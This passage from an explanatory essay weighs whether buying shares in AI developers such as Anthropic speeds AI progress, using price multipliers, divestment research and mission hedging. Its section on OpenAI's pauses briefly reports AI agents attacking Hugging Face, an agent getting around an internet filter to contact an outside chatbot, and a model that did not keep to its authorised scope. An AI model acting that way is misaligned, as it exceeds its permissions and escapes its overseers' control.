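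The effect of funding on caution depends on its form. Money from new shares, which has no repayment date, makes a pause easier to afford, while a promise to buy computing makes it harder. With the money from the offering and the private sale, Anthropic would have had about $250 billion, before fees and whatever it has spent since September. It owed $69.8 billion under its commitments over the following 12 months, so it could pay for more than three years at that rate without selling anything.

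### How investors reacted to the pauses

OpenAI had less money to spare than Anthropic, and it slowed down several times in 2026. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it paused part of its training for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned training run until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). On September 20, an agent in another training run got around an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and operation involving tool use by its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported.

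On September 28 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what OpenAI had authorised it to do. Bloomberg reported the next day that OpenAI was seeking the $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. OpenAI evidently did not expect the pauses to deter investors.

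The lower price OpenAI accepted in November is poor evidence that the pauses hurt it. The Financial Times' sources blamed the high valuation, the losses and the amount of money OpenAI needed. The Straits Times did list growing concern about AI safety, along with oil prices and bond yields, among the reasons investors had become wary of technology shares. But an investor who fears an accident may want more caution. OpenAI's shares also don't trade on an exchange, so no daily price shows what investors thought of each pause.

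The pauses show that a developer with more than $665 billion of commitments can still stop some of its work for a few weeks, but they don't show that OpenAI would sacrifice much revenue for safety. OpenAI had a commercial reason to stop as well as a moral one, because many customers would refuse to buy a model that exceeds its instructions, and another break-in could have brought lawsuits or new laws. It also kept releasing products, including GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security research, the day before it received the $11 billion.

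A more direct test came on November 30, when Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft. The company was also moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety and security work. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, citing the Financial Times, reported a rise of 8%, which would have added roughly $100 billion to the company's market value.

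Investors did not punish the delay, but it is much less certain that they welcomed it. Rumours had spread that weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption, and some buyers may have thought that a model guarded so closely must be very powerful. In the same essay, Amodei proposed laws that would slow Anthropic's competitors too. Analysts expected funds that track stock indexes to buy up to 30% of Anthropic's shares by the end of the year, which gave other investors a reason to buy first. The share price had also moved by about as much on its second day of trading, without any news about safety.

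The delay was easier for Anthropic because it had already sold its shares when it announced the decision, 11 days after they began trading. Buyers had some warning, because the prospectus disclosed that Anthropic had delayed training a new model for more than a month to protect it from theft (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026)). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the new delay (Ortutay's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026)). If so, the new delay is evidence against Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did.

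A six-week delay is short compared with the time it takes to develop a model, and Anthropic can keep selling its current models in the meantime. Investors might react very differently to a six-month delay, because by then most of the models that brought in its recent revenue would be out of date.

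## Buying shares in a listed developer

Since November 19, 2026, anyone with a brokerage account has been able to buy shares in Anthropic. A private investor's few thousand dollars are tiny compared with the sums in the earlier cases. But many people who expect AI to make its owners rich also fear it, and want to know whether buying the shares speeds up its development.

### Where the money goes

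Suppose a person buys $10,000 of existing shares in a developer worth $1 trillion. This is a secondary purchase, so the money goes to the seller, who might be an employee buying a house or a fund moving into bonds.

The developer may still gain later if the purchase pushes up its share price. Economists measure this effect with a price multiplier, *M*, which is the number of dollars a company's market value rises when someone buys one dollar of its shares. If *M* is 1, the purchase adds $10,000 to the developer's market value, or one part in 100 million. If the developer then sells $30 billion of new shares that year, the higher price brings in an extra $300.

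In general:

extra funds per dollar of shares bought = *M* × *I* / *V*

Here *I* is the value of the new shares the developer issues and *V* is the developer's market value. In the example, each dollar spent on shares brings the developer 3 cents. The result depends heavily on the multiplier and the amount of new shares.

| Price multiplier | No new shares | $30 billion of new shares | $100 billion of new shares |
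|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | $0 | $0.30 | $1 |
| 1 | $0 | $300 | $1,000 |
| 2.5 | $0 | $750 | $2,500 |
| 15 | $0 | $4,500 | $15,000 |

These figures assume that the price stays higher until the developer sells its new shares, and that it uses the higher price to raise more money. It might instead sell slightly fewer shares and raise the same amount. Its existing owners would then keep a little more of the company, and it would buy no extra chips.

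The $300 a developer would gain from a $10,000 share purchase would pay for about a quarter of a second of computing at the rate Anthropic was spending in late 2026. A customer with a $25 monthly subscription also pays a developer $300 a year, although the developer has to spend part of that on serving the customer. If a million people each bought $10,000 of shares, the developer would still gain 3 cents per dollar, or $300 million in total, enough for less than three days of Anthropic's computing.

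### Buying in the offering itself

Most of the money spent in a public offering reaches the developer. In Anthropic's offering, about 2% of the money went to its seven founders, who sold more than 23 million of their own shares, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). So if someone bought $10,000 of shares at the offering price, about $9,750 went to Anthropic, before bankers' fees.

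But the offering had more than enough buyers, so someone else would have bought these shares. This buyer's only lasting effect was to add slightly to the demand that the banks considered when they set the price. If demand in an offering affects the price as it does on an exchange, the same formula applies. With a multiplier of 1, $79.4 billion going to Anthropic and a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the purchase added about $530, so displacement was about 95%.

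Someone who waited until trading opened paid $111.50 a share. If the seller had bought at $83 the day before, about a quarter of that price was the seller's overnight profit.

If an offering has too few buyers, however, the developer may get the full value of each extra order. OpenAI's difficulty completing its November 2026 funding round suggests that a developer can have too few buyers even when investors value it at more than $1 trillion.

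### How far does a purchase move the price?

In standard finance theory, the multiplier for a single company is close to zero, because if its share price rises without any news about the company, other investors sell the shares and buy similar ones until the price falls back. *In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* (Gabaix and Koijen, 2021) collects evidence that the theory is badly wrong.

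Funds that track a stock index have to buy a company's shares when it joins the index, even if nothing about the business has changed. Economists can therefore use these purchases to separate the effect of buying from the effect of good news. The estimates of the multiplier that Gabaix and Koijen collected from index changes range from 0.7 to 2.5, and one based on dividend payments is 0.8, so 1 is a reasonable guess for an ordinary company.

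Studies of individual trades suggest a multiplier of about 15, but this is probably too high for the shareholder calculation. Large investors split a purchase into many small trades, so a study of single trades may attribute to one trade a price rise that the whole series caused.

Gabaix and Koijen's own estimate is for the stock market as a whole. They looked for purchases by large institutions that couldn't be explained by conditions affecting all investors, and measured how prices moved afterwards. They found that selling $1 of bonds to buy $1 of shares raises the market's total value by about $5, with estimates between $3 and $8. They argue that this happens because many funds have to keep a fixed percentage of their money in shares, so few investors will sell when prices rise.

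The $5 figure applies to people who buy a fund that holds the whole market. Suppose someone moves $10,000 from bonds into such a fund, raising the market's value by $50,000, and the $1 trillion developer makes up 2% of the market. The developer's value rises by about $1,000, and it raises an extra $30 when it sells $30 billion of new shares, a tenth of the effect of buying its shares directly.

Many economists would still expect no effect. Before publishing, Gabaix and Koijen asked 192 people on Twitter and 102 people connected with an online finance seminar how much a $1 billion purchase of American shares would raise the market's value. The median answer in both groups was zero. Bouchaud's *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* (2021) gave their result some independent support. It started from a theory of how buy and sell orders move prices and also arrived at a multiplier of roughly 1 to 10.

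### When many investors refuse to buy

Research on divestment, which means selling shares in companies one objects to, covers the reverse case. *The Impact of Impact Investing* (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2025) estimates how much divestment raises a company's cost of capital, the return it has to offer investors. A higher cost of capital should lead a company to give up some projects, because they no longer earn enough to cover it.

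The estimate depends on how much money socially conscious investors control, how many companies they avoid, and how closely the shares of those companies move with the rest of the market. Such investors hold less than 2% of American stock market wealth. If they all avoid a company, other investors have to hold about 2% more of it. Those investors want only a slightly better return for the extra risk, because the shares of a large group of "dirty" companies move much like those of a large group of "clean" ones.

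Berk and van Binsbergen estimated that divestment at this level raises the cost of capital by 0.44 basis points, so a company that had to offer investors a 10% return would have to offer 10.0044%. On $30 billion of new shares, the difference is about $1.3 million a year. The increase was 8 basis points when they used a trade group's much higher count of socially conscious investors, Berk said in Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Why Divestment Doesn’t Hurt “Dirty” Companies*. He and van Binsbergen calculated that such investors would need more than 80% of the market to have a substantial effect. The other 20% would then have to hold five times as much of the avoided companies as they otherwise would.

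They also found that joining or leaving the index tracked by the world's largest social index fund had little effect on a company's share price or cost of capital.

### Why the estimates differ

The two pairs of economists differ partly because they measured different things. A noticeable change in share price can mean only a small change in the cost of capital. Suppose a company pays its shareholders 3% of its share price each year, and those payments grow steadily. If the price falls by 2%, new buyers can expect to earn only about 6 basis points more a year.

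Even so, the disagreement remains. If the 2% of investors sold their shares and the multiplier was 1, the price would fall by 2% and the cost of capital would rise by those 6 basis points, more than ten times Berk and van Binsbergen's estimate. Their model assumes that the remaining investors will readily swap one share for another, but Gabaix and Koijen's evidence suggests that many funds can't or won't.

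The test with the social index is inconclusive because the funds that follow it may own very little of each company. If they owned 0.2% of a company and sold all of it, the price would fall by 0.2%, assuming a multiplier of 1. Ordinary daily price movements would easily hide a change that small.

Neither estimate was made for a company like Anthropic. Berk and van Binsbergen's result depends on investors having good substitutes, and one developer is a much less ordinary investment than a quarter of all American companies. The Korea Times called Anthropic the first publicly traded frontier AI company, so investors who want to own only a frontier developer have few alternatives until OpenAI lists. The offering included only about 5.8% of Anthropic's shares, according to Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). With so few shares available to trade, a purchase might move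 the price further. The multiplier could therefore be above 1, though nobody has measured it.

A higher multiplier matters less if the cost of capital has little effect on developers' decisions. A company that expects a new model to earn back its cost several times over won't cancel the training run because investors want a return 0.01 percentage points higher. It will care much more about whether it can raise the money at all.

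### Companies that respond the wrong way

Divestment may also make a company behave worse. *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing* (Hartzmark and Shue, 2026) found that "brown" (heavily polluting) companies polluted considerably more when their financing costs rose, while "green" companies barely reduced their environmental impact when theirs fell.

One plausible reason is that a company short of money keeps its old equipment running and puts off investing in cleaner replacements. The consequences are large because brown companies have much more pollution to add or cut than green ones. Hartzmark and Shue noted that a 1% change in emissions at a brown company matters far more than a 100% change at a typical green one.

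An AI developer short of money might similarly cut safety testing or rush out a product to bring in revenue. But the comparison is weaker for the pace of AI development, because an old power station can keep polluting without new investment, while a developer needs large amounts of new money to train a more capable model. Withholding money from a developer could therefore make it both slower and less careful.

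Hartzmark and Shue also criticised investors for avoiding brown companies even after they improve, because this gives the companies little reason to try. Investors who boycott every AI developer likewise give developers little reason to take more care. They would give developers more reason if they promised to buy shares in any developer that met a particular safety standard, provided that the investors had enough money for a developer to notice.

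### When the effect is negligible

Together, the counterfactual product and the non-financial channels give five conditions for a purchase to have a negligible effect:

- The buyer gets existing shares, or new shares that other investors would readily have bought. Only the small effect on the price is then left.
- The developer isn't short of capital, so a little more money buys almost no extra progress.
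- The buyer gains no useful votes or information, and so can't change the developer's plans or help a competitor.
- Nobody thinks better of the developer because this person invested.
- Rivals don't respond. A competitor may react to a record offering, but not to one more small shareholder.

A private buyer of Anthropic shares clearly meets all of these conditions except the second. Anthropic had about $250 billion after its offering, but Goldman Sachs analysts don't expect it to take in more cash than it spends in a year until 2030, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*. It will probably need more outside money before then. It may borrow some of that, as Amodei told CNBC he would like to do at some point. The share price would then affect its funding less directly, although lenders may offer better terms to a company that could easily sell shares to repay them.

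A commenter in the forum discussion *Ethical AI investments?* thought the largest technology companies might be ethically safe to invest in, because Google was probably already spending as much on AI as it could use effectively. That argument has weakened as data centres have become more expensive. *Investing in light of AI risk*, a post by an investor who avoids Nvidia shares, points out that some large cloud companies now issue bonds solely to build AI infrastructure. The need to borrow suggests that money at least partly limits how much these companies can build.

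Even a negligible effect is a reason not to buy shares if avoiding them costs even less. *Analyzing divestment* (Christiano, 2019) argues that the first dollar of divestment is extremely effective for its cost, because an investor with a well-balanced portfolio loses very little by holding slightly less of one company. If cutting the holding by 10% costs the investor $1 a year, cutting it by 20% costs roughly $4, while the effect on the company only doubles. This is a good case for holding somewhat fewer AI shares than one otherwise would, but a weaker one for selling them all, because the cost of divesting grows faster than the benefit.

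### Exceptions

Buying shares has a much larger effect in an early funding round. Thiel's $2.3 million for DeepMind and Tallinn's investment in Anthropic bought new shares when few others wanted them. Berk and van Binsbergen similarly recommend that investors who want to do good should fund worthwhile projects that nobody would fund for profit.

Large funds are also an exception, especially if they act together. If pension funds jointly bought $20 billion of the $1 trillion developer's existing shares, the price would rise by 2% at a multiplier of 1, and the developer would raise an extra $600 million when it sold $30 billion of new shares. That is the same 3 cents per dollar, but managers and rivals would notice a buyer of that size, and the managers might listen to its demands.

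Shareholders with enough votes can influence a company directly. Berk and van Binsbergen suggest that concerned investors buy shares and vote, because selling usually gives the votes to someone who cares less. This would achieve little at Anthropic, because the founders can outvote everyone else on general matters. Votes are more useful at companies such as Microsoft, where no founder has a majority.

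Share prices also affect hiring. A developer that pays its staff partly in shares can offer the same pay with fewer shares when the price is higher. If it gives staff $20 billion of new shares a year, a 2% rise in the price saves it about $400 million worth of shares. These shares count towards *I* in the formula, so a developer can benefit from a higher price even in a year when it sells no shares to investors. It can also use its shares to buy other companies. A rising price may attract researchers too, though it can make existing researchers rich enough to leave.

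A well-known person can influence a developer without much money, by endorsing or condemning it. On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling the company unsafe. Its signatories included the Nobel Prize-winning economist Oliver Hart (Mint, *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*). Another signatory, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, urged people to think twice before investing (The National, *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say*, 2026).

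Anthropic still sold all its shares above the planned price range, so the statement can't have discouraged many investors. It might have more effect on researchers choosing an employer or on officials writing new laws. *The Unintended Consequences of Divestment*, a paper mostly about how divestment can backfire, acknowledges that the stigma from a campaign can influence managers as much as financial pressure does.

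### Holding shares in order to give more later

A donor to AI safety might buy shares in AI developers, hoping to have more to give if AI advances quickly. Roth Tran (2019), in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?*, called this strategy mission hedging. A foundation that fights pollution, for example, might hold extra oil shares so that it has more money to spend if the oil industry grows and pollution gets worse.

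In an invented example, a donor invests $10,000, and fast and slow AI progress are equally likely. A broad fund grows to $11,000 either way. AI shares grow to $18,000 if progress is fast but shrink to $4,000 if it is slow, which also averages $11,000. The better investment depends on how much good a donation does in each case.

| If progress is fast, a dollar of safety work is worth | Average value of donating the broad fund | Average value of donating the AI shares |
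|---|---|---|
| Three times as much as if it is slow | 22,000 | 29,000 |
| Half as much as if it is slow | 8,250 | 6,500 |

Mission hedging works in the first case because the donor has the most money when it is most useful. Fast progress could instead make donations less useful, if researchers ran out of time to spend them well. The donor should then avoid AI shares and keep more money for a future in which progress is slower.

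Another problem is that AI shares may not follow AI progress very closely, according to the essay *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn’t Mission-Hedge AI Progress*. It compared industries' revenue with their share returns from 1973 to 2013 and found an average correlation of only 0.21, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that the two always move together. After subtracting the movement of the whole market, the correlation was 0.04. Shares in chip companies had a correlation of 0.17 with scores on AI tests, hardly higher than the general American market's 0.15.

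The author estimated that a simple portfolio of AI shares would have a correlation of at most 0.3 with AI progress. At that level, AI progress would account for about 9% of the variation in the portfolio's returns. In the author's model, mission hedging usually did worse than borrowing to invest in a well-diversified portfolio, but it did better under some assumptions, particularly if the AI shares were very volatile and followed progress closely.

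The forecasts in that essay date from April 2022, before Anthropic was listed. Anthropic might be a better hedge than Google was then, because it makes nearly all its money from AI models. But its shares could fall even while AI advanced quickly, if OpenAI or a free Chinese model pulled ahead. Investors' fears about debt and spending can also lower prices without any slowdown in research. WGCU reported that the Nasdaq had fallen more than 11% between early October and Anthropic's debut, partly because of such fears.

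The AI safety field may also have more than enough of this hedge already. Anthropic's founders have pledged to donate shares worth about $120 billion at the offering price, and some of that will probably go to safety research. Safety groups may have more money than they can use well if Anthropic's shares rise sharply, and may lose several large donors at once if the shares crash. A new donor who wants to give when money is scarce might therefore do better with investments that have little to do with AI.

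Roth Tran told the American Economic Association (2019) that mission hedging was "a specific strategy for specific foundations" and that she wasn't arguing against divestment in general. A university whose mission isn't tied to climate change, for instance, would have no mission-hedging reason to hold oil shares.

### Can owners judge fairly?

Critics of mission hedging argue that people who own AI shares will find reasons to favour AI companies. Suppose a foundation official owns $1 million in AI shares and must decide whether to fund a campaign for a law that would halve the shares' value. The official would lose $500,000 if the campaign succeeded, and may sincerely conclude that the law is a bad idea without noticing the money's influence. Someone with $10,000 in shares would lose only $5,000, and most such people don't decide where grants go.

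For an official like that, bias could matter far more than the effect on the share price. By the earlier calculation, buying $1 million of shares gives the $1 trillion developer about $30,000. A biased decision about a $5 million grant could easily do more harm. There is little direct evidence of how much owning AI shares changes people's views, so any estimate of the problem's size is a guess.

Owning shares doesn't always lead people to favour speed. Anthropic's shares rose when it delayed training its next model, and a shareholder who remembers that may come to support delays. People who sold their shares on principle can also be biased, because they want to believe they were right.

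A mission hedger also has to sell their shares eventually to donate. Selling is hard when the price has been rising for years, and the owner can always decide that the greatest need is still to come. A foundation can reduce this problem by setting rules for selling in advance and having different people manage its shares and choose its grants. A private investor can't separate the two jobs but can choose a broad fund, which makes any one developer a small part of their savings. This only partly removes the conflict, because frontier laboratories and their hardware and infrastructure suppliers make up nearly 30% of a fund that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, according to *Investing in light of AI risk*.
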